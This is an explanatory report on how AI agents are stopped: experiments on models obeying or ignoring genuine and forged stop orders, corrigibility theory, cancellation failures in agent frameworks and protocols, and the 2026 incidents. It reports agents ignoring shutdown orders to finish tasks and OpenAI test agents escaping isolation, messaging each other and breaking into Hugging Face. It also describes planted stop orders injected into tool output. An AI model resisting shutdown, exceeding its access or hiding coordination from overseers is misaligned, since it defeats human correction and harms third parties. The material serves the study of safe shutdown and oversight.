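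DeepSeek, by contrast, stopped far more often without the authentication check. With the check, a fifth of its replies were neither a stop nor more work, perhaps because of the extra options and formatting rules. Authentication always adds a way for a genuine order to fail, and for this model it caused more failures than it prevented.

Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a check, the agents that obey genuine orders are the easiest to stop with planted ones. Gemini and Qwen fit this description, but the conclusion is weaker when the orders compared have the same wording. The planted orders all used the overseer's wording, while the overall rates average six wordings. The last two columns compare genuine and planted orders in the overseer's wording only. Fable 5 stopped for 96% of these genuine orders and one of the 32 planted ones, while Kimi and DeepSeek stopped for all the genuine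 orders and five planted ones. These models could evidently tell the two apart fairly well from where the text appeared, though 50 genuine and 32 planted orders per model are too few for precise rates.

When there was no check, the models' response depended heavily on wording. On Terminal-Bench 2, the models together missed 3% of the overseer's orders, 24% of the plain requests to stop and 31% of the budget warnings. Fable 5 alone missed 70% of the budget warnings. An operator stopping an agent by message should therefore write that a person is ordering an emergency halt, and avoid any suggestion that time is running out.

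In the runs that let models check signatures, the improvement probably came less from the checking than from the instructions, which told the models in advance that a stop order might come and how to respond. Kimi requested a successful check for only 27% of orders on Terminal-Bench 2, and GPT-5.6-Sol for 7%, yet both stopped more often than in the runs without checking. If the instructions were the cause, they could also help a forger. Every signature in the main experiment was genuine, so a model that obeyed every order would have had a perfect score. The models' responses to forged signatures remain untested, but GPT-5.6-Sol usually stopped without checking and would probably have obeyed many forged orders. It would be safer for the harness to check every signature itself and discard forgeries before the model sees them.

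### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the model's commands do not run and no process ends when it agrees to stop. The model also got only one reply on the two benchmarks, or two if it requested a check. Yue sent three orders, but a replay can't show whether a model that ignored one would have obeyed the next.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore the most realistic of the three, although the estimates do not show whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

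All the tasks involved software. Each test covered only what the model did after the order arrived, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending an order would count as fully compliant. Other experiments have found that some models interfere with a shutdown to finish a task.

### Stop orders from the computer the agent is using

A stop order can also appear in the output of a machine the agent is working on. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that server operators can use to ask an AI agent to stay away or stop. Like the file website owners use to ask search engines not to visit certain pages, the signal works only if the recipient cooperates.

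The main experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much older than the models in ShutdownMod. An agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, a stop order appeared either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

Neither OpenAI model stopped in any of 40 trials. After the order to stop, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. None of the 20 summaries mentioned the order when it was in the command output, while all 20 mentioned it when it was in the conversation, a more prominent place, but only after the agent had finished.

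Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the order appeared in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. With so few trials, Gemini's true stopping rate could be from 56% to 94%.

The test is strict because it fails even an agent that runs two more harmless commands before reporting the order. Continuing after the order would be serious if the agent were deleting emails.

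Asking an agent not to start worked better than asking it to stop. When the server displayed a login notice barring AI agents, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials. Across four models, agents withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. A server owner who wants to keep agents away would therefore do better to show the notice at login than after they have started work.

Munirathinam counts it as a success when an agent stops because of text in a command's output, while Biyani and colleagues count it as a failure. Both choices are defensible, because a server's owner may have good reason to stop an agent on it, but the agent cannot tell the owner's text from text that someone else put there. Google's models stopped readily in both studies, so Gemini 2.5 Flash looks the most cooperative in Munirathinam's study and Gemini 3.1 Pro looks the most gullible in the study by Biyani and colleagues.

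### Ending the run instead of asking

Munirathinam also added software to the harness to check the result of each action before the model received it, and end the run if the result contained the stop order. On a simulated task, this stopped six models in all 120 trials. When stopping was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models each stopped in at most five of 20.

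The score of 120 out of 120 was guaranteed, as Munirathinam acknowledges, because a model that never receives the result cannot act on it. The trials did confirm that the software worked with six real models. Without it, agents left to decide for themselves whether to stop took 195 further actions after the order.

The software never halted a run by mistake in 60 trials with harmless output. But it looked only for the standard line and did not check who had written it, so anyone who could put that line on a web page the agent visited could stop the agent every time, whereas the orders planted in ShutdownMod worked only if a model accepted them. If the harness is going to obey stop orders without the model's judgement, the orders need a signature that the harness can check.

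### Why an agent might have a reason to continue

An agent usually cannot achieve its goal after it has been switched off. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that this gives agents with almost any goal a reason to avoid being shut down, even if nobody designed them to want to survive.

The ShutdownMod results only partly fit this theory. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% when the order came in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last tenth, and more replies near the end mentioned almost being finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance was lowest at the end, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. Suspicion and misused commands explain many of the missed stops at least as well as a determination to finish. The theory matters more for future agents that plan further ahead and can do more about a stop they expect.

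Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the reason to resist.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers agents that learn from rewards. Suppose a robot gets more reward for fetching boxes outdoors than for sorting them indoors, but its owner switches it off and carries it inside whenever it rains. The robot may learn that going out brings less reward and stay in on dry days too. The paper looks for learning methods that such interruptions do not distort in the long run. Q-learning, a common method, already qualifies because it values an action by the best that could follow, not by what the robot actually did next. The paper models an interruption as directly replacing the agent's choice of action, which assumes that the signal arrives and works. A forged signal would also halt the robot, but repeated forgeries would not teach it to avoid being stopped.

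"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) showed that a robot can have a reason to accept being switched off if it is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for the owner to decide is worth 6 if the owner knows which case it is and blocks the action when it is harmful. A robot that is certain the action is good expects to gain nothing by waiting, even if it is wrong.

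The basic game assumes that the owner's order always gets through and that nobody else can send one. Even if the link loses every stop order, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so lost orders alone never give the robot a reason to ignore stop orders. But if forged orders block more than two-thirds of the good actions, waiting is worth less than 2, and the robot serves its owner better by ignoring all stop orders.

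Armstrong also proposed **utility indifference**, which means compensating an agent for being stopped. If finishing is worth 10 to the agent and stopping is worth nothing, the designer adds 10 whenever a stop order comes, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or provoking one. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) points out that an agent that does not care whether the order comes has no reason to keep its own off switch working. It would not spend even a little effort repairing a broken antenna, so somebody else has to maintain the link. The compensation also depends on what the agent observes, so a convincing forgery would stop it too.

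**Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs.** The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the researchers behind ShutdownMod, proved in 2024 that agents meeting some seemingly reasonable conditions will often try to cause or prevent their own shutdown, even if they have to give up something else they want. One of those conditions is that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Thornley proposes dropping it, so that the agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would rather write five reports in a day than four, but has no preference between running for one day and running for two. It then has no reason to give anything up to run longer. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to have preferences like these and have begun to do the same with language models.

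Thornley describes a shutdown button that sends a signal to shut the agent down, so he too assumes the signal arrives. His agent would presumably not spend resources to repair a broken link or block forged orders, because the only benefit would be a change in how long it ran. An operator using any of these methods would still have to get genuine orders to the agent and block forged ones.

### What developers ask of their models

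Anthropic trains its Claude models, which include Fable 5, on a document that explains how they should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), published in January, makes the right response to a stop order depend on its source:

- If Anthropic really wants to pause the model or stop an action, the model should comply and say so if it disagrees.
- Businesses that deploy the model, and their users, may also stop it as far as their role allows, and the model should not undermine this.
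- Instructions in documents, search results and the output of tools are information, not commands.
- If somebody has stolen the model, or a group inside Anthropic is bypassing the company's official procedures, the model no longer has to support their attempts to control it.

Anthropic's reason for the first rule resembles the earlier argument about doubtful orders. It says that doing nothing "is rarely going to be harmful" and that being able to stop the model is an important safeguard. "Rarely" allows for exceptions such as the chemical plant and the half-moved database. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic says that abandoning a task midway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting, but that passage is about a model that has its own doubts, not one that has been ordered to stop.

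Anthropic says the model should comply with requests that genuinely come from Anthropic, but should normally assume that it is not talking to Anthropic and distrust unverified claims that it is. The model therefore could not tell a real order sent as ordinary text from a fake one. Anthropic does let the model be less wary of messages that ask for more caution. In its example, a message of doubtful origin in the user's turn tells the model not to swear, and the model can obey because it would do the same if the user had asked. By the same reasoning, it should usually obey an order of doubtful origin to stop the user's task.

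Fable 5's results fit the rule about documents and tools, since it stopped for only one of the 32 planted orders. The rule may also explain some of the genuine orders it missed. In the Terminal-Bench runs without a check, Biyani and colleagues added the genuine order to the end of the terminal's output, where a model trained to treat such text as information has some reason to ignore it. On SWE-bench, where the order replaced the output, Fable 5 missed only 4%. The two benchmarks also used different tasks, so this explanation is only plausible.

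Written rules do not guarantee that models will behave the same way, even when one company makes them. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain request to stop, without a check, in 50 SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5 stopped every time, while its Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of the tasks.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model should follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. Without an exception for stop orders, a developer's instruction to finish every task would override a user's order to stop one.

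The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a principle of supporting human correction, shutdown and monitoring, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). OpenAI describes the aim as good judgement in unfamiliar situations while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the change may be smaller than the new principle suggests.

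OpenAI's 2025 version gave instructions found in tool output no authority by default, much as Anthropic does. GPT-5.6-Sol still stopped for 12 of the 32 planted orders.

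## Does stopping an AI agent stop the work it has started?

Suppose a shop has an AI agent that buys its stock. At 2:00 pm the agent instructs a payment service to send a supplier £4,000 at 2:10, schedules a job that will order more stock at midnight, and asks a haulage company's agent to book a lorry. At 2:05 the shop's owner discovers that the supplier's bank details are forged and kills the shop agent's process.

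The agent can issue no new instructions, but all three pieces of work continue:

- The payment service sends the money at 2:10. It checked the agent's credentials when it accepted the instruction, and it doesn't need the agent to be running.
- The haulage company's agent books the lorry with its own credentials. It may try to report back and get no answer, but by then the booking exists.
- The scheduler starts the job at midnight. If the job's first step is to launch the purchasing agent, the agent is running again.

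Revoking the agent's credentials at 2:06 might change none of this. Zhu and Wang describe a similar case, in which an operator gets a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and that message still leads to an action. The operator's observations are all correct, but they don't show that the work is over.

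### Leaks inside the agent's own software

Work within the harness can also continue after a stop. Developers often build harnesses with an agent framework, a toolkit that includes ways to pause for a person's approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six frameworks: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

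Each test was the smallest program that could show a particular fault, and none used an AI model. Instead of sending an email or a payment, the tool added a line to a log, which showed whether the tool had acted before or after the stop. Khan found four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What happens | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Leak during approval | Another action in the same step goes ahead while a person is deciding | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
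| Repeat after a pause | An action from before the pause happens again when the run resumes | Both versions of LangGraph |
| Orphan after cancellation | The framework reports that the run is cancelled, but a tool finishes its action | All six, for at least one kind of tool |
| Action after a time limit | The framework or its host program reports a timeout, but the action still happens | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

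CrewAI is missing from the first row because it requests human review only after a tool has run. Its time limit was also faulty, because it reported the timeout only after the late action had finished.

The first failure occurs when an agent requests several actions at once. Suppose a shop requires approval only for refunds, and its agent tries to refund a customer and email her that the refund is on its way. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. If the owner then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

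Deciding faster would not help, because the framework completes the other actions in the step before it hands control to the person. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated programs on LangGraph to see which actions ran while approval was pending. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval in their own branch. A developer can therefore prevent the problem by placing the approval before every action that should wait for it.

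In Python frameworks, orphans occur because slow tools often run on a separate thread, which Python has no safe way to interrupt. Cancelling the run makes the framework stop waiting for the thread, but the thread carries on. Khan found that in three of the Python frameworks, a tool written to pause regularly and hand back control did stop. In JavaScript, even that kind of tool finished its action. So whether a cancellation works can depend on a programming detail that the operator never sees.

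Khan also tested Temporal, a system companies use to make long-running programs survive crashes. It prevented repeated actions because it records each completed step and reuses the result. A tool that never sent Temporal heartbeats, or regular check-in signals, still acted after cancellation. When the same tool sent them, it received the cancellation and did not act.

### How often models trigger the leak

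The approval leak occurs only when a model requests multiple actions together. Khan connected four models to LangGraph and ran each model 100 times on each of three tasks that tended to produce such requests. An action leaked in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

The important action leaked whenever a model combined it with another request. This was almost inevitable because the test program put the approval in one branch and the action in another. The experiment therefore measures how often these models combine requests, which newer models may do more or less often.

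The rate also depends heavily on the task. On τ-bench, an independent collection of simulated customer-service tasks, models mostly looked things up in parallel but made changes one at a time. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs consisting of two separate actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Of the 165 τ-bench tasks Khan examined, 60 require at least two changes, so leaks are often possible even if they are uncommon.

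Public bug reports give some support. Khan found 13 first-hand reports of such failures: six of repeated work, five of mishandled parallel approvals and two of cancellations that did not stop the work. None describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding on another, though operators might not notice this. The evidence for that failure so far comes from experiments.

### A gate in front of every action

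Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that each tool must ask for permission immediately before it acts. The tool sends the name of the run and a label for the action, such as "refund for order 512". The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
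4. If the action needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The first rule stops an orphaned thread from acting, even if it keeps running after a cancellation. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, no action took effect after cancellation. The check added about a millisecond to each change.

All this holds only if every action passes through the gate. In the simplest version, the developer adds the check to each tool, and a tool the developer forgets still runs unchecked. Khan therefore used the operating system to block every network connection except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error message, which is much easier to notice than an action that silently goes ahead. These rules don't cover a tool that writes to a shared file or passes data to another program on the same computer. Khan blocked those routes with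 further restrictions, which each operator would also have to set up.

The position of the gate matters too. If the agent's tool in the shop had checked the gate when it sent the payment instruction at 2:00, the gate would have allowed the payment five minutes before the owner wanted to stop it. The gate could have stopped the payment only if the payment service had checked it at 2:10, just before sending the money, and a service that belongs to another company will probably never do that. The owner must also notify the gate that the run is over, since killing the agent's process does not do so.

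### What a cancellation request promises

Agents reach other companies' systems largely through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to other agents. Both let the sender cancel a request, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

For an ordinary MCP request, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that the server stop work when it receives a cancellation, but lets it ignore one for a request that "cannot be cancelled". The client gets no confirmation. Over the web, closing the connection counts as a cancellation, so the server should also stop work on a request if the agent's process dies or the link fails. A dropped connection can therefore stop work that nobody meant to stop.

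For longer work, a server can reply with a "task", a reference number that the agent uses to ask for the result later. Tasks began as an experimental part of MCP and became an official extension in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A task is designed to outlast the connection, so killing the agent does not cancel it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server is "not obligated to actually stop the work" even when asked to cancel, and only has to acknowledge the request. The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may go on to finish.

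The earlier rule was more misleading than the current one. Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams* records that a server receiving a valid cancellation had to mark the task as cancelled, but only "should attempt" to stop it. An operator could therefore have seen a task marked "cancelled" while the work continued. Under the current rule, the operator can keep checking the task's status until it reaches a final state. The protocol does not require this, and it lets the client delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. An operator who wants to know whether the work has stopped should keep the record.

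The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* similarly requires the server to try to cancel the task, "but success is not guaranteed", because the task may have finished or reached a stage that does not allow cancellation. Repeating a cancellation request does no harm, so an operator on an unreliable link can send it several times, but a later attempt may produce a "task not found" error if the server has already cancelled the task and deleted its record. A2A also lets agents cooperate without seeing each other's internal state, so the shop cannot check whether the haulage company's agent has passed the work to a third agent.

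Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for one A2A service, says that if an agent supports cancellation, developers should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it. But a lack of updates is weak evidence that the work has ended.

The defence company Anduril has had to account for machines that are hard to reach, and its software can put a delivery deadline on an order to start a task, after which it stops trying to deliver the order. That deadline has usually passed by the time somebody wants to cancel the task, so a cancellation can have its own deadline. The agent can confirm or deny the cancellation, which gives the operator more information than an acknowledgement of receipt.

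### How fast revocation spreads

Revoking a token does not require the agent's cooperation. Under OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, someone sends the token to the service that issued it, which can invalidate it almost at once. But the services that accept the token may continue to do so until the revocation reaches them.

| How a service checks the token | When it stops accepting a revoked one |
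|---|---|
| It asks the issuer every time | At the next request |
| It asks the issuer and reuses the answer for five minutes | Up to five minutes later |
| It checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time itself | When the token expires, often up to an hour later |

How long a revocation takes to have its full effect varies by service. Google tells developers only that it may take some time. Microsoft notifies some of its services of revocations directly, and warns that this can take up to 15 minutes. In 15 minutes, an agent making five requests a second could make 4,500.

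Waiting long enough lets the token expire, but it doesn't stop work like the payment and the lorry booking. Zhu and Wang add that the agent may have used the token to obtain another, which can remain valid after the first expires.

### Proving that a withdrawn authority can do nothing more

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang published a protocol for establishing that an authority somebody has withdrawn can cause no further actions. Suppose every permission that the shop gives its agent carries a generation number, currently 7. A shutdown has four stages:

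1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger records that generation 7 has ended, after which nobody can issue or pass on permissions under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services that the agent could reach and of messages in transit.
2. **Fence each service.** Every service on the list records that generation 7 has ended and refuses any later action under it. For each relevant action that it accepted before the fence, it produces a receipt.
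3. **Account for the messages.** Each message between services has its own number. A record must show that the receiver accepted it, a fence rejected it or it expired.
4. **Give a verdict.** If the evidence is complete, the verdict is "quiescent". If it shows work still under way, the verdict is "not quiescent". If something is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "indeterminate".

The first two stages are separate because the ledger cannot change every service at the same instant. Until a service has its own fence, it may still accept actions under generation 7. The receipts account for those actions.

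The third stage is necessary because two services can each correctly report that they have no work while a message is travelling between them. Counting messages would not be enough, because the totals would still match if one message got lost and another arrived twice.

The protocol also avoids stopping work that another customer has validly authorised. For example, the haulage company's agent may be filling one lorry for both the shop and another customer. The agent can continue if the other customer's permission is enough on its own, but only after the service has formally moved the job to that permission. Otherwise, an agent could keep doing the shop's work by relabelling it.

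Zhu and Wang built a version of the protocol and ran 17 test cases, all of which ended as they had specified. In the central comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action when the stop came. In both cases that used only a cancellation, the worker acknowledged it, but the action still went ahead. Retiring the authority without a fence did not prevent the action either. In both cases that retired the authority and used a fence, the service rejected the action. The fence also held after a restart, and against a program that had loaded its data before the shutdown.

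A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways, for example so that a message appeared to be sent after the shutdown, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44. These results are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but not that the protocol would work with real payment services or mail providers, because the tests ran on local files and contacted no outside service.

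The proof that a "quiescent" verdict is never wrong rests on nine assumptions. The most demanding are that the list of services is complete, that each service can refuse old permissions and list everything it has accepted, and that every message has a record. Proving that the process eventually finishes requires two more assumptions, that evidence eventually arrives and that the remaining work is finite. As with the Two Generals problem, no protocol can guarantee an answer over a link that may stay broken, so the verdict remains "indeterminate" while evidence is missing, and the protocol never treats a timeout as success.

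Because of that caution, about 18% of shutdowns will start out indeterminate if each shutdown involves 20 services and each service independently has a 99% chance of supplying its evidence promptly. A service that offers no fence and no way to inspect its work makes the verdict permanently indeterminate, and many services are like that today. The verdict could still be useful, since the owner could see from it which company to call.

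The shop's money could still go out after a "quiescent" verdict. If the payment service last checked the permission at 2:00, it would issue a receipt for an action accepted before the fence, and the payment would go ahead at 2:10. The fence would block the payment only if the service checked the permission again before sending the money.

### Passing the stop down a chain of agents

An agent can start sub-agents, which can start others. If stopping them all depends on each agent passing the order on, an operator who kills the first agent removes the only one that could pass it to the rest. One of the complaints Khan collected was about a cancellation that did not reach the deepest running agent.

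Suppose an agent has started five sub-agents, each of which has started five more, and a stop order gets from one agent to the next 99% of the time. The order reaches all 30 sub-agents only about 74% of the time. If it fails to reach one of the first five, that agent and the five it started keep running. If the operator instead keeps a list and contacts every agent directly, one failure leaves only one agent running, and the operator can see which one to try again.

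*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends such a list for organisations that test AI agents, whose behaviour is less predictable than usual during testing. The test environment records all the work that each agent starts or delegates and the permissions it uses, and the agents cannot alter the record. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks.

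The list can also go out of date during the shutdown. If an agent starts a sub-agent just after the operator reads the list, nobody stops the new one. The operator should therefore withdraw the agents' ability to start work before reading the list, as Zhu and Wang's first stage does.

This works inside one organisation. Reid and colleagues distinguish that setting from two harder ones: a shared platform, where several organisations have agreed on rules, and the open internet, where no one is in charge. On a shared platform, the operator can ask for the agreement to include a right to stop delegated work. On the open internet, the operator can only request a stop, with no guarantee that it will happen.

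### Time limits on orphans

A lease that the parent agent must keep renewing can stop a sub-agent that no stop order reaches. In a long chain, however, the delays can add up. Suppose there are four levels of agents with five-minute leases. The operator stops renewing the first agent's lease, but just before it expires, that agent renews its sub-agent's lease for another five minutes. If each sub-agent does the same for the next, the last agent may run for 20 minutes. If no lease may outlast the parent's, all four levels stop within five minutes.

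When an MCP task reaches its time limit, the server may mark it as failed and delete its record, but the protocol does not require the underlying work to stop. An operator who mistook this limit for a lease could lose track of a job that was still running.

The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) time limits for ordinary requests are more useful. A client may restart the clock whenever the server reports progress, which suits work that is slow but proceeding normally. MCP also recommends a maximum that progress reports cannot extend, since a faulty server could otherwise keep a request open indefinitely.

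### Work that starts when the agent falls silent

Stopping an agent sometimes triggers new work. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent's heartbeat signal stops. Such a program need not be malicious, since many companies run a backup system that takes over when the main one stops responding. A purchasing agent's backup might be a second copy with the same forged bank details.

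The operator must therefore disable such a task before stopping the agent. If the agent provides a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement should take over first. Combined with Zhu and Wang's first stage, Lu's advice gives the shop owner this order of work:

1. Disable anything that starts when the agent falls silent.
2. Withdraw the agent's ability to start or delegate work.
3. Stop the agent and everything on the list, including the midnight job, and revoke their access.
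4. Remove saved instructions and settings that could restart the work.
5. Have a separate program check for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access.

The last step is easier than it may seem, because a program can check whether a process is still running without understanding what the agent was trying to do. But Lu points out that a successful check applies only to what it covered. It would miss a lorry booking on another company's computer unless someone had set it up to look there.

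Searching for hidden triggers takes time, which is a problem if the agent is doing harm in the meantime. The owner can instead block the agent's actions at a gate but leave its process running, so the heartbeat continues while someone looks for whatever depends on it. This works only if the heartbeat does not pass through the gate. If even that would take too long, the operator may have to stop the agent first and deal with the backup afterwards.

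### What nobody can call back

Once the £4,000 has left the account, the owner can only ask the bank to try to recover it, and the recipient may already have withdrawn it. The owner also cannot take back a customer list the agent has sent to another company. Lu notes that a shutdown affects only activity still under the operator's control and may be unable to undo a change to another organisation's systems. Zhu and Wang's verdict likewise does not cover completed actions or information that somebody has already seen.

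The remaining defence is to delay actions that cannot be reversed. Suppose the time the owner takes to notice a bad payment is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 20 minutes. The ten-minute delay in the example would give the owner time to stop about 39% of bad payments, and a one-hour delay about 95%. But the one-hour delay would also make every genuine payment an hour late. Most suppliers would not notice, but a customer waiting at the counter for a refund would. A delay helps only if the payment service honours cancellations made during it, so the owner should check this before letting an agent use the service.

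## Who may order an AI system to stop, and what must its makers provide?

The shop's owner was free to stop the agent as soon as the forged bank details were discovered. In two cases in the summer of 2026, the party that wanted an AI system stopped did not control it. In one, the US government distrusted a model's safeguards, and in the other, a company was under attack from agents whose source it did not know.

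### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to Perez, it was the same model as Mythos 5 but with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

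The government had ordered a partial stop, but Anthropic could carry out only a complete one because it could not sort its users by nationality.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the company had received only verbal evidence of it. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic complied, but argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

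Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a false stop, because Anthropic had an interest in keeping its product on sale and the government has published neither the directive nor its legal basis. The stop began within hours, but the full restart took 19 days. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they left each other messages and reached the internet through a server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for help with the test.

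| Date | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response remained unaware of what it meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, and staff traced the activity to the test | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring, after the agents had overloaded the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
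| By 16 July | Hugging Face's monitoring | Hugging Face removed the intruder and published a warning |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Both companies, by comparing stolen credentials | OpenAI blocked the test from running at all |

OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, but for 22 days after the June alert nobody decided to send a stop command, so the process failed at the first of the seven steps.

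Hugging Face had the opposite problem. It noticed the attack but could act only on its own servers, where it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company did not know which model was behind the attack, so it had no one to contact. OpenAI (2026) later credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the agents kept running and continued to attack OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July.

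According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The connection between the agents and the attack emerged three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

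Shutting everything down took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version running. OpenAI evidently had no complete list of what was running.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. It commissioned an independent review from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both the advice of 27 June and the response after 19 July. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in *The Hugging Face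 incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it said they "should have".

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it decides to stop its own agents. The procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has four stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
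2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring brings up worrying activity.
3. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The two limits add up to an hour. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several clusters of machines, so stopping them within an hour would have been soon enough to prevent much of the damage. A faster attack might be over by then. Control Room, OpenAI's system for halting research jobs, takes at most 35 seconds once somebody has decided to use it, so the decision is by far the slowest part.

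Staff might have let the run continue after the 27 June alarm even under the new rule, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue. The alarm had detected real activity, but the responders correctly traced it to a test of hacking skills, where some hacking is expected, and judged that the run could continue. The rule would have helped only if they had understood that real activity inside a test can also be a reason to pause. OpenAI is therefore writing down which behaviors require escalation, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

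It is also working towards fully automatic shutdown by building tools that halt every test of a given kind at once and a mechanism that ends a test if nobody responds to the alert. This is sensible for internal tests, since a false stop wastes some research time, while a missed one led to a break-in at another company. However, the monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

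OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used this incident to improve its monitors, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different incident.

### Stop duties in Europe and Korea

The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state, a term the Act does not define. Article 26(5) requires an organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a serious risk. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may run again.

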